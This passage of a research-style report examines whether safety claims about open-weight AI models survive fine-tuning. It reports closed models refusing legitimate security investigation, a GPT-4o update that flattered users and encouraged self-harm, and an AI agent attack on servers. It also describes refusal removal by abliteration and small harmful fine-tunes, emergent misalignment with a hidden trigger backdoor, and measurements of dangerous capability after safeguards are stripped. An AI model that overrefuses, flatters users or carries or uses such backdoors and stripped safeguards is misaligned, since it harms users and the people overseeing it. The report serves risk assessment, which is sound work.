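# Which safety claims about open-weight AI models survive fine-tuning

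## Open-weight models and the safety claims made about them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model acquires in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, has 116.8 billion parameters in a 60.8 GiB file, small enough to run on a single 80 GB graphics processor. The DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM families also include open-weight models. People often call such models open source, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of them come without the data and training pipeline that produced them.

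Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders check what the developer says about it, lets organisations keep sensitive data on their own machines, and allows safety research that needs more access to the model's internals than an online service offers. Open-weight models are also strong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts them 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models on common benchmarks, depending on the capability. The safety claims that developers publish with the weights therefore matter to the decision to release. Developers base these claims on tests of the released model or of variants they made themselves, but anyone who downloads the weights can make more variants.

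### How a model comes to refuse

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, the developer trains the model on billions or trillions of examples, from which it picks up broad knowledge of language and the world. This stage uses most of the computing. The run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million GPU-hours on NVIDIA H100s. Post-training then turns the resulting base model into something people can use. One technique is supervised fine-tuning, which continues training on a chosen set of examples to improve the model in some domain or teach it a style of answer. Another is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's good outputs and penalises its bad ones.

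A refusal is a reply in which the model declines a request, such as one for help with a crime. During post-training, developers train models to refuse some requests. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Post-training adjusts the same weights that store the model's knowledge of chemistry and Python, and later training can adjust them again.

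That later round need not be expensive. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of memory for a large model. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) keeps each weight matrix W frozen and trains two thin matrices, U and V, whose product is a small correction to W, so the model computes with W + UV instead. The main data path in gpt-oss is 2,880 numbers wide, and a square matrix of that width has about 8.3 million entries. If U has 16 columns and V has 16 rows, together they have about 92,000 entries, or 1.1 per cent as many. *TamperBench* (2026), a test suite for how well safeguards withstand changes to the weights, lists LoRA among the methods that make such changes accessible.

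When a model runs on its developer's servers, its refusals are one of several barriers to misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. A system can include a filter that blocks a harmful request before it reaches the model, or a harmful answer before it reaches the user.

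### What release changes

An open-weight release gives users the model but not the system the developer runs around it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes publishing a filter alongside the weights as well worth doing, but a user who runs the model can easily switch the filter off. Microsoft and NVIDIA similarly warn companies in joint guidance that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights (quoted in Help Net Security, *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, 2026).

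Users can also alter the model itself. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals by accident.

Developers cannot recall open weights after releasing them. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the update was excessively flattering and, worse, encouraged self-harm. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had over 3 million monthly downloads when they wrote. Taking a model off hosting sites makes it harder to find but does not remove the copies people have already downloaded, and a corrected version helps only those who choose to install it. Tse and colleagues call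 open release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse that decision.

Open and closed models differ less than some of these contrasts suggest. Closed models are also vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse), and where a company lets customers fine-tune a hosted model, they can override its safety training that way. A developer of open weights can also release a model in stages. Z.AI, the Chinese developer that co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, first gave its GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners in controlled settings, then opened wider access through an online interface, and published the full weights last. This gives the developer time to find problems before publication. Once the weights are public, the only protection left is whatever the developer managed to build into them.

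### Arguments that a model is safe enough

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Feakins (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, traces the practice to fields such as aerospace, nuclear power and car-making, and notes that safety cases now feature in the policies of leading AI developers. The UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adopts, adds that the system must be safe "for a given application in a given environment". That definition is hard to apply to open-weight models because the developer does not know the application or the environment, and there will be many of each.

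*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds. An inability argument is that the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting. A control argument is that it could not do so given the measures around it, such as monitoring. A trustworthiness argument is that it could cause the harm but reliably won't. The fourth kind, deference to the judgement of credible AI advisers, is for much more powerful systems and is not discussed further here. Control and trustworthiness arguments both rely on something that stops the model's abilities from being used for harm, a filter in the first case and a trained disposition in the second, so for open weights it makes sense to treat them together as arguments from safeguards.

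The inability argument fits open weights surprisingly well. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, define inability as holding "even absent any safeguards", so removing the safeguards leaves the argument where it was. The 2024 report by Clymer and colleagues goes further and builds modification into the argument's steps:

1. A red team, meaning people paid to think like attackers, works out how someone could do serious harm with the model if it were unrestricted. Their own example of "unrestricted" is open-sourced.
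2. The team designs proxy tasks, such that a model that fails them could not carry out those plans.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model to do the tasks, and it still fails.
4. The developer argues that fine-tuning would have brought the ability out if it had been there.
5. The developer argues that the model will stay incapable as it learns, or as people modify it, for as long as the deployment lasts.

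The fifth step is the difficult one because the deployment of an open-weight model has no end date. Goemans and colleagues argue that the safety case for an open release may need more foresight, and a risk model that allows for the future, because nobody can take the release offline.

Arguments from safeguards fare much worse. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) make such an argument for an assistant that customers use over the internet. They assume that the underlying model could give real help to someone planning large-scale harm, so they cannot argue from inability and must rely on six safeguards. They do not claim that their case applies to open-weight models, but it is useful to ask what would happen to each safeguard if the weights were released.

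| Safeguard in the example | What it depends on | After anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The weights | Travels with every copy; any holder can change it |
| Identity checks on customers | Accounts | None, since there are no accounts |
| Classifiers on inputs and outputs | The developer's servers | Each user decides whether to run them |
| Account bans and reports to the police | Accounts and logs | None |
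| Cash rewards for reported jailbreaks | A developer able to act on the reports | Still turns up weaknesses, but cannot repair existing copies |
| Retraining against new jailbreaks every 24 hours | The developer's servers | Helps only users who install the update |

Only one row survives, and the user may edit it. The example also assumes that the developer will bring the risk back down within about a month of seeing it rise, and that the safeguards will stay in place throughout the deployment. A developer who has published the weights can't promise either of these things.

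This matters more as models improve. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rest on the claim that models lack dangerous capabilities. It expected models to eventually cross the thresholds for those capabilities, after which developers would have to argue that something stops them from doing harm. A company with an open model would then have mostly refusal training to rely on, without the full set of safeguards available for a closed model.

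### Two claims about one model

OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss contains an example of each kind of claim. The first is a propensity claim, which describes what a model tends to do. OpenAI gave gpt-oss-120b disallowed requests, and another model graded the replies. In the hate category of the standard test, it judged 99.6 per cent of the replies not unsafe. On a harder test built from longer, more realistic conversations, the figure for non-violent wrongdoing drops to 69.2 per cent, so the strength of a propensity claim depends on the requests used to test it. Unless otherwise noted, the card's results are for the default model, the one in the published file.

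The second is a capability ceiling, an upper bound on what a model can do in a stated domain even if it never refuses. OpenAI trained versions of gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology and chemistry, and in hacking. Its safety advisers concluded that even these versions did not reach "High", the threshold for dangerous capability in the company's internal safety framework. The claim covers fine-tuned versions as well as the published model, but how far it extends depends on how well OpenAI simulated an attacker. The model card describes the assumed attacker as technically skilled, with strong training infrastructure, relevant data and a large computing budget.

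### A notation for modified models

A few symbols make the difference between the two claims easier to work with. These symbols do not come from any of the works cited so far.

Let θ0 be the released weights, a single very long list of numbers. Let B be a modification budget: the data, computing, money and expertise that some actor can spend on changing them. Let R(B) be the set of all weights that the actor can reach from θ0 with budget B. Write p(θ) for the share of harmful requests, on some fixed test, that a model with weights θ goes along with, and c(θ) for its score on some test of dangerous ability when the people testing it get the best out of it. An ordinary propensity claim then says

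p(θ0) ≤ ε

for some small number ε. In the hate example ε is 0.004. This is a statement about one point. A modification-robust claim has to hold across a whole region:

p(θ) ≤ ε for every θ in R(B).

A capability ceiling for an open-weight model has the same form, with a limit K in place of ε:

c(θ) ≤ K for every θ in R(B).

The closest published idea is probably Tse and colleagues' advice that developers should consider a distribution of possible downstream variants and judge capability by what a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning. The notation adds an explicit B.

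With a budget of zero, R(B) contains only θ0, and the robust claim is the same as the ordinary one. R(B) never shrinks as B grows, so a claim that fails at one budget also fails at every larger one. The smallest budget at which a claim fails is its breaking point. (Strictly, this is a frontier, since an actor short of skill may make up for it with data or money, but for most purposes it can be treated as a sum of money.) Every propensity claim has a breaking point, since Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards and that defences can at best make this onerous. A ceiling claim also fails at some budget, provided a model of that size can be dangerous at all, because an actor with enough resources could ignore θ0 and train the whole network from scratch. The original training run of gpt-oss-120b gives a rough idea of that scale. Its 2.1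 million chip-hours would cost about $4 million at an assumed rental price of two dollars an hour, before paying for data, staff and failed attempts. The developer of a capable model therefore cannot claim that it is "safe under any fine-tuning" and has to specify the budget B for which the claim is meant to hold.

The right value of B depends on who might modify the model. In their example safety case, Clymer and colleagues worry about a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Tse and colleagues distinguish four types of actor: ordinary users who never touch the weights, skilled developers with one machine and public tools, professional teams who can fine-tune a whole model, and actors with resources comparable to the developer's own. They also observe that the types interact. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and upload the result, which an ordinary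 user can then download. B should therefore be the budget of the most capable actor willing to publish a modified model, even if the actor who seems most likely to do harm has far less.

Finally, a developer can test p(θ0) on a file it already has, but a claim about R(B) covers far more versions than anyone could test, and a single bad one refutes it. A developer who has tried twenty modifications and found no failures has evidence about those twenty and must argue that the claim holds for the rest. The difficulty of that argument depends on how large B must be before R(B) contains a version that breaks the claim, which researchers can at least try to measure for each kind of claim.

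## Propensity claims and why they fail when weights are changed

A propensity is the rate at which a model with one particular set of weights shows some behaviour over a stated set of inputs. The notation p(θ) leaves part of this unsaid. Written out for a set of inputs D and a marking rule J, it is

p(θ) = the average, over inputs x in D, of Pr[J(x, y) = 1],

where y is the reply that a model with weights θ gives to x, and J gives 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The formula needs a probability because models choose their words partly at random. In many tests J is a second model that grades the replies. Anyone who changes D, J or the amount of randomness is measuring a different propensity, even if the weights stay the same.

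Small changes to D can change the figure a lot. In October 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, released a test of how AI models respond to requests that a terrorist might make. According to ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo*, the group put more than 200 requests to each model in three rounds and varied the user's stated purpose. Users who declared themselves terrorists got a usable response in just under 2 per cent of cases, as The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports, compared with 16.9 per cent for users who said they were safety researchers. A developer could truthfully publish either figure. Harder inputs are also possible, since the group's pilot, which graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, used only single questions, with no follow-up and no second attempt after a refusal. Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails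 Under Test* describes it as close to the easiest test possible for that reason.

A model's propensities are separate from its abilities and from its developer's intentions. A model may know a lot of chemistry or none, whether it refuses every question about nerve agents or tries to answer them all. Meta's use policy for its Llama 3.1 models prohibits harmful and illegal uses, but the policy has no effect on what the models output.

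### Why refusals are cheap to lose

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, undid the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reviews later results. One team fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 with up to 70 billion parameters and cut their refusal rate on a set of unsafe instructions from 100 per cent to about 1 per cent. Another removed a model's safeguards with 100 malicious examples while keeping its other abilities, and a third removed GPT-4's safeguards with 340 examples.

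These costs are low partly because safety training changes little beyond the opening of a reply. A model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained models with their base models and found that the two differ most in the first few tokens of their replies to harmful requests. When the researchers started a base model's reply with a few words of refusal, the model usually went on to refuse, even though it had no safety training. On this account, safety training mostly teaches a model to open with something like "I cannot", and the model then continues the refusal as it would continue any other text, so later training only has to change the opening.

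Refusal is also simple inside the model. At each layer, the model's state is a vector h, a long list of numbers. A direction is a vector r of the same length, and the dot product r·h measures how strongly the state points that way. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) identified one such direction in each of 13 open chat models. Suppressing it made the models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Abliteration, the permanent removal of this direction from a model's weights, needs no training run. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that free tools can do it to a small model in minutes.

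A model can stop refusing harmful requests and still distinguish them internally from harmless ones. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined the internal states of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters at two points in a prompt, the end of the user's instruction and the end of the formatting markers that follow it. The states grouped mainly by whether the instruction was harmful at the first point, and by whether the model was about to refuse at the second. Even when the model accepted a harmful instruction, its state at the first point still grouped with those for other harmful instructions.

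Grouping alone could be a coincidence, so Zhao and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the model's state. They took harmless instructions, such as a question about how to "kill" the lights in a room, and added a question about whether the instruction could cause harm, to which the correct answer is no. Pushing the model's state along the harmfulness direction changed its answer to yes. Pushing along the refusal direction still produced "No", which is a kind of refusal but also the correct answer here. This difference suggests that the two directions carry different information.

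Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed its internal signal of harmfulness, but the signal no longer led to a refusal. The harmfulness directions differed from one category of risk to another, while the refusal directions were more alike, which may explain why refusals on unrelated topics tend to disappear together. They used the surviving signal to build a detector of unsafe inputs, which did about as well as Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained for that job. A company that fine-tunes an open model in good faith could use such a detector, but someone who removed the model's refusals on purpose would not run it.

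Most of this work used models much smaller than the best open ones. Newer models that reason about safety rules before they answer may spread refusal more widely through the network. Tamper-resistant training, which is meant to make refusals harder to remove, has a similar aim. So far neither seems to have stopped people for long. According to CBS News, Tech Against Terrorism found models online that have had their refusals removed and are only months behind the frontier.

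### Harmless training that lowers safety

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 chat model on ordinary, harmless sets of instructions and answers, and both models then gave harmful responses more often. Later researchers saw the same effect after training on school mathematics problems, and found that training a model to reason at length could do even more damage.

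Fraser and colleagues asked how reliably anyone can measure this. They fine-tuned two small instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on each of two widely used general-purpose datasets with no safety-related questions. They repeated each pairing five times, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the order of the examples, and saved a copy after each of five passes through the data. Together with some further runs, this produced 150 fine-tuned copies. They tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe instructions in 44 categories, and scored each by the share of instructions it fulfilled, as judged by another model.

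Fine-tuning made the model substantially more harmful in every combination of model and dataset, but the size of the increase was much less certain. In the most extreme case, two copies of Llama trained on the same data with the same settings scored 0.73 and 0.82. On 440 instructions, that is a difference of about 40 harmful requests fulfilled, due only to chance. Scores also varied when the researchers tested a single copy several times, and they varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. A developer who fine-tunes once and tests once can't tell whether a good score is due to the method or to chance.

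The researchers also tested whether the fine-tuning process itself made the model more harmful. They kept the questions in the datasets, replaced the human-written answers with Llama's own, and trained Llama on the result. Harmfulness rose far less, and for one dataset it fell at first. New content seems to cause most of the increase, which is a problem because people usually fine-tune a model to add new content.

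A higher compliance score does not always mean proportionately more harm. Fraser and colleagues measured the toxicity of replies to hate-speech requests and found that it rose clearly in a fine-tuned Mistral model but changed much less in a Llama model, although compliance had gone up in both. One of the Llama model's replies counted as fulfilling the request even though the text was essentially harmless.

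Results from models with 1 and 7 billion parameters don't establish what happens to one with hundreds of billions, and the damage varies even among small models. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Llama 2 chat model that others had adapted for medicine. The model still refused all of a set of 100 plainly harmful requests, but one automated method of searching for jailbreaks succeeded against it 31 per cent of the time. A company that tested the model only with direct requests would have missed this weakness.

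### Narrow training with wide effects

A refusal benchmark can detect lost refusals if someone runs it on the right inputs. The effect reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) is harder to catch. Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and several open models on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The examples contained no discussion of ethics or politics. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about a fifth of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none.

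The wider misalignment disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, even though the assistant's code was the same. So insecure code is not enough to cause the effect, and the model seems to learn something about the kind of assistant that would slip flaws into a user's program. The insecure-code model also refused harmful requests far more often than a model fine-tuned to comply with them, yet it gave more misaligned answers to the unrelated questions. A good refusal score is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning has left other dispositions unchanged.

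In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. Its answers on other subjects were then misaligned only when the trigger was present. Someone testing that model without knowing the trigger would have correctly measured a low p(θ), but for a D that left out prompts containing the trigger.

Betley and colleagues published an expanded version in *Nature* in January 2026, in which some models gave misaligned responses in as many as half of cases. Soligo, Turner and colleagues offer an explanation for the spread in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026). They found that a model can learn to give bad advice in only one field, but keeping the change there takes extra pressure during training. General misalignment fits the same examples with a smaller change to the weights and is more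 stable.

For a propensity claim, this is a different problem from deliberate removal. A developer might reasonably say that its claims don't cover people who set out to break the model. But someone who collects flawed code for a security project isn't trying to break it, and can't predict from the purpose of the fine-tuning which other dispositions will change. Fraser and colleagues do class the insecure-code data as narrowly adversarial, and ordinary business data is much less likely to have such a large effect. Still, the owner of a fine-tuned copy can't learn much about it from the published figures for the original weights, and has to test it again, on more than refusals.

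### Modified models in circulation

Many people publish models with refusals removed. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. In November 2026, the AI policy publication Transformer counted over 6,500 models tagged as stripped of safeguards. Wider definitions give larger counts. The 2025 study *Uncensored AI in the Wild* examined 8,608 Hugging Face repositories to trace the growth of models modified to bypass safeguards. CBS News cites Tech Against Terrorism's count of more than 29,000 repositories that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards in late September 2026. None of these is a count of distinct models, because people often upload the same modified model several times in different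 compressed formats.

Tech Against Terrorism's October test gives some idea of how these copies behave. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that the group tested 162 models with 627 prompts and ranked 134 of them. A model failed if it gave even one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject, or if it scored below 90 out of 100 for how consistently it refused, weighted by the severity of the subject. Of the ranked models, 81 failed, 51 did not fail but gave some useful advice, and two, both from Anthropic, passed.

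All 13 abliterated models the group tested failed. That alone is weak evidence, since three in five of the ranked models also failed and one bad answer was enough to fail. Stronger evidence comes from comparing two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 97 as Meta published it and about 3 after abliteration. CBS News also reports that unmodified open-weight models scored about as well as closed ones. A buyer who compared published refusal rates would have seen little reason to treat open and closed models differently.

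Copies with refusals removed also appear sooner after a model's release than they used to. ENTER.CO, citing WIRED, reports that the average delay was more than 24 days in 2024 and is now less than three. This summer, builds advertised as a refusal-removed version of an Alibaba model appeared within a day, and researchers ran one of them on a laptop. An ordinary user can therefore download such a version within days of a popular model's release, so the breaking point for refusals is close to zero.

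The benchmark measures whether a model provides what the user asked for, not whether anyone could act on the answer. Tests such as the Safety Gap Toolkit and OpenAI's study of gpt-oss address that second question, which depends on the model's abilities. CBS News reports that the group found no evidence of terrorists or extremist groups using the models, apart from one extremist chatbot. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told the broadcaster that "abliterated" does not mean "harmful", because refusals also block useful work. He gave the example of Hugging Face's investigation of an attack on its servers by OpenAI's agents. Advanced closed models misidentified the investigators' requests as an attempted exploit and refused them, so the company used Chinese open-weight models. This is a good reason not to treat every modified copy as a threat, but it doesn't support a developer's claim that its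 model refuses harmful requests.

### Whether cheap repair rescues the claim

If refusals are cheap to remove because they rest on something simple, they ought to be cheap to put back. Chhabra and colleagues show that they can be, at least in part. Their method takes the refusal direction of the original model and writes it into the weights of a fine-tuned version, without any further training. Where a layer of the fine-tuned model would have produced the state h, the repaired layer produces

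h′ = h + βr,

where r is the original refusal direction. The factor β depends on the input. It should be large when h resembles the states that harmful requests produce, and close to zero otherwise, so that the repair leaves ordinary work alone.

A simplified form of the repair, applied to the medical Llama model, reduced the success rate of the automated jailbreak search from 31 to 4 per cent. The success rate of another attack, which manipulates how the model selects words, fell from 18.4 to 10.8 per cent, but that of a milder version rose from 1.4 to 2.8 per cent. The repair worked better with the original model's direction than with the one extracted from the fine-tuned model. Other dispositions also seem easy to restore. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to realign a model with emergent misalignment.

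The objection is right about the cost, but a modification-robust claim covers every version in R(B). Repair adds repaired versions to that set without removing the stripped ones. Chhabra and colleagues worked with models adapted for medicine, law and finance, whose owners presumably want them to refuse harmful requests. But anyone who wants a model without refusals can leave it unrepaired, or take a repaired copy and strip it again.

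Because refusals are easy to restore, a more modest claim is possible. A hospital that fine-tunes an open model can restore them, test the copy it uses, and make a propensity claim about that copy. This is useful, given that Fraser and colleagues think most well-intentioned developers don't know that their fine-tuning has reduced safety. But the original developer can't make this claim in advance.

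### Dispositions that may cost more to instil

Refusal may also be unusually easy to remove, because the model only has to answer harmful requests the way it already answers harmless ones. Training a model to hold a consistent political outlook, or to deceive its user reliably, might need far more data. If so, a developer could concede that its model's refusals won't survive fine-tuning and still claim that nobody with a small budget can give the model a particular bad disposition.

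There is some evidence that some propensities take more training to change than others. Nous Research, an American AI lab, retrained Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B to reduce what the lab regards as Chinese state-aligned bias. Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba's AI to say things China usually censors* reports that the share of answers containing propaganda fell from 22 per cent to 1 per cent, on the lab's own evaluation, after training on about 52.8 million tokens. A generous guess for removing refusals is 100 examples of 500 tokens each, or 50,000 tokens, about a thousandth as much.

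Even at the larger figure, training is cheap. It takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so one pass over this data needs about 8.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. One H100 at 40 per cent of its peak speed would finish in about six hours and cost $12 at the rental price of $2 an hour assumed earlier. Writing and selecting 52.8 million tokens of good examples surely cost Nous Research much more, as did any failed attempts. The lab was not trying to find the smallest amount of data that would work. It concludes that the values in any open model are "only ever one fine-tune away", though it has an interest in saying so.

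Emergent misalignment also suggests that a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's propensities. Six thousand examples were enough to produce broadly malicious answers, though only about a fifth of the time and on selected questions. A model that pursued a hidden aim through weeks of work, in situations its training never covered, would have to behave that way much more consistently and be good at planning and concealment. If giving a model such a disposition turns out to be difficult, much of the difficulty may lie in developing the abilities it requires.

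## Capability ceilings and how developers estimate them

The value of a capability ceiling depends on which version of the model people test and how hard they try. For an open-weight model, at least three values matter:

- The released ceiling is the most dangerous help that anyone can get by prompting the published weights, with the refusals still in place.
- The refusal-removed ceiling is the most help that anyone can get from a copy that no longer declines harmful requests.
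- The trained ceiling is the most help that anyone can get after also training the model in the dangerous domain itself, within some modification budget B.

A model might score 5 points on a test of dangerous knowledge as published, 40 once someone removes its refusals, and 55 after a month of training on material similar to the test's. If real danger starts at 50 points, a developer who measures only the first score or the first two will wrongly conclude that the model is safe to release, because someone else could train it past that threshold in a month.

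In the notation introduced earlier, the trained ceiling is

C(B) = the maximum of c(θ) over all θ in R(B).

Any realistic budget is enough to remove refusals, so R(B) contains the published weights, the refusal-removed copy, and every version with extra training. C(B) is therefore at least as high as the other two ceilings, and it is the only one that limits what anyone with budget B can do.

It is also the most expensive to estimate, and until recently few developers seem to have tried. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the main open-weight developers' disclosures and found no sign that they had tested for dangerous abilities after removing safeguards. Meta said it had evaluated its Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but did not report its methods or results. Alibaba's report on Qwen 2.5 included a brief safety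 evaluation based on compliance rates, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for R1.

### Measuring what refusals hide

The toolkit itself, which comes from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the released and refusal-removed ceilings. The difference between them is the safety gap. Ideally, a tester would put realistic dangerous questions to both versions of a model and compare the replies with expert answers. Dombrowski and colleagues know of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They measure two simpler things instead and multiply them:

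u(θ) = a(θ) × p(θ).

Here u is the model's usable dangerous capability, a is its accuracy on a test of relevant knowledge, and p is its rate of compliance with harmful requests, as before.

The toolkit measures accuracy with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The toolkit also takes as the model's answer whichever of the letters A, B, C and D is most probable as the first token of its reply. This works even if the model's most likely reply is a refusal, so refusals don't lower its accuracy score. To measure compliance, the researchers used another model to write 1,111 harmful questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and an automated grader to decide whether each reply complied.

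Suppose, for illustration, that a model answers 70 per cent of the knowledge questions correctly and complies with 2 per cent of harmful requests. Its usable capability is 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.014. Someone then removes its refusals, which lowers its accuracy to 69 per cent and raises its compliance to 95 per cent. Its usable capability is now 0.69 × 0.95 ≈ 0.66, almost fifty times as high, despite the small drop in accuracy.

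The real results are similar. Dombrowski and colleagues removed refusals from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of many sizes, either by abliteration or by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. The biology results below are for abliteration, except those for the largest Llama and the smallest Qwen, which are for fine-tuning because abliteration failed. The last two columns are calculated from the rounded accuracy and compliance figures.

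| Model | Accuracy, before and after | Compliance, before and after | Usable capability, before and after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.57, 0.56 | 0.02, 0.67 | 0.01, 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.66, 0.66 | 0.03, 0.85 | 0.02, 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73, 0.74 | 0.00, 0.98 | 0.00, 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.82, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.99 | 0.15, 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (fine-tuned) | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.03, 0.80 | 0.03, 0.68 | 0.65 |
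| Qwen 2.5 0.5B (fine-tuned) | 0.51, 0.45 | 0.74, 0.51 | 0.38, 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.67, 0.65 | 0.75, 0.92 | 0.50, 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.75, 0.74 | 0.43, 0.99 | 0.32, 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.20, 1.00 | 0.16, 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.84, 0.84 | 0.21, 0.98 | 0.18, 0.82 | 0.65 |

Removing refusals hardly changes accuracy, except in the smallest Qwen model. Nearly all of the increase in usable capability comes from the models complying with more requests, which suggests that safety training had suppressed their answers without changing their knowledge.

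Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens as models get bigger, which is broadly right, though the trend isn't smooth. Llama 8B has the widest gap in the table because the published version complied with almost nothing. When every Llama model is fine-tuned on the 51 harmful examples, the gap grows from 0.32 for the smallest to 0.65 for the largest, with a small dip at 70 billion parameters.

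A gap can also widen because the safeguards improved. Between the 1.5B and 72B versions of Qwen, usable capability rose by 0.23 with refusals removed and fell by 0.33 with refusals intact, so more than half of the widening came from the published model refusing more reliably. A developer could even narrow the gap by making refusals less reliable. Usable capability after refusals are removed is therefore the more relevant measure for estimating ceilings, and it rises with model size in both families when the removal method stays the same.

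### Where multiple-choice questions mislead

A model that guessed at random on four-option questions and never refused would get a usable capability score of about 0.25 from the toolkit. The usual correction for guessing turns an accuracy a into (a − 0.25)/0.75. This lowers the smallest Llama's accuracy from 0.57 to 0.43 and the largest's from 0.85 to 0.80, so the largest model scores almost twice as high as the smallest after the correction, compared with one and a half times as high before it. The toolkit's scores are more useful for comparing versions of one model than for judging how dangerous any of them is.

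Multiplying the two rates also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous requests as on harmless exam questions. Dombrowski and colleagues warn that their measure will be too high if models do worse on the dangerous ones. Their data gives some reason to suspect this for fine-tuned copies. When they had another model rate replies to 100 harmless trivia questions, Llama 8B's score fell from 0.93 to 0.70 after harmful fine-tuning. The multiple-choice test did not detect this damage, as the model's accuracy on the biology questions stayed at 0.73. Abliteration did much less harm, leaving the trivia score at 0.92, and the largest Llama lost only five points even from fine-tuning.

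Multiple-choice tests can also overestimate a model's capability. Picking the right option out of four takes one step and no tools, whereas a model that helps with a cyberattack may have to run programs, read the results and change its plan. *CyberDualEval* (2026) comes closer to this by testing ten leading open and closed models on vulnerable applications taken from real reported flaws and hacking competitions. The tasks range from analysing the software to demonstrating that the flaw exists to writing a working exploit. The test records whether the model agrees to help and whether its answer is correct, but its main concern is how much work it would still take to turn the answer into an attack. In the test, the models that most consistently refused risky requests also refused too many safe ones.

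A better test would improve the estimate of the refusal-removed ceiling, but it would not measure the trained ceiling. The toolkit's harmful fine-tuning examples include requests about assassination and stock-market manipulation. A model fine-tuned on 51 of them learns to comply with such requests but is unlikely to learn virology.

### OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

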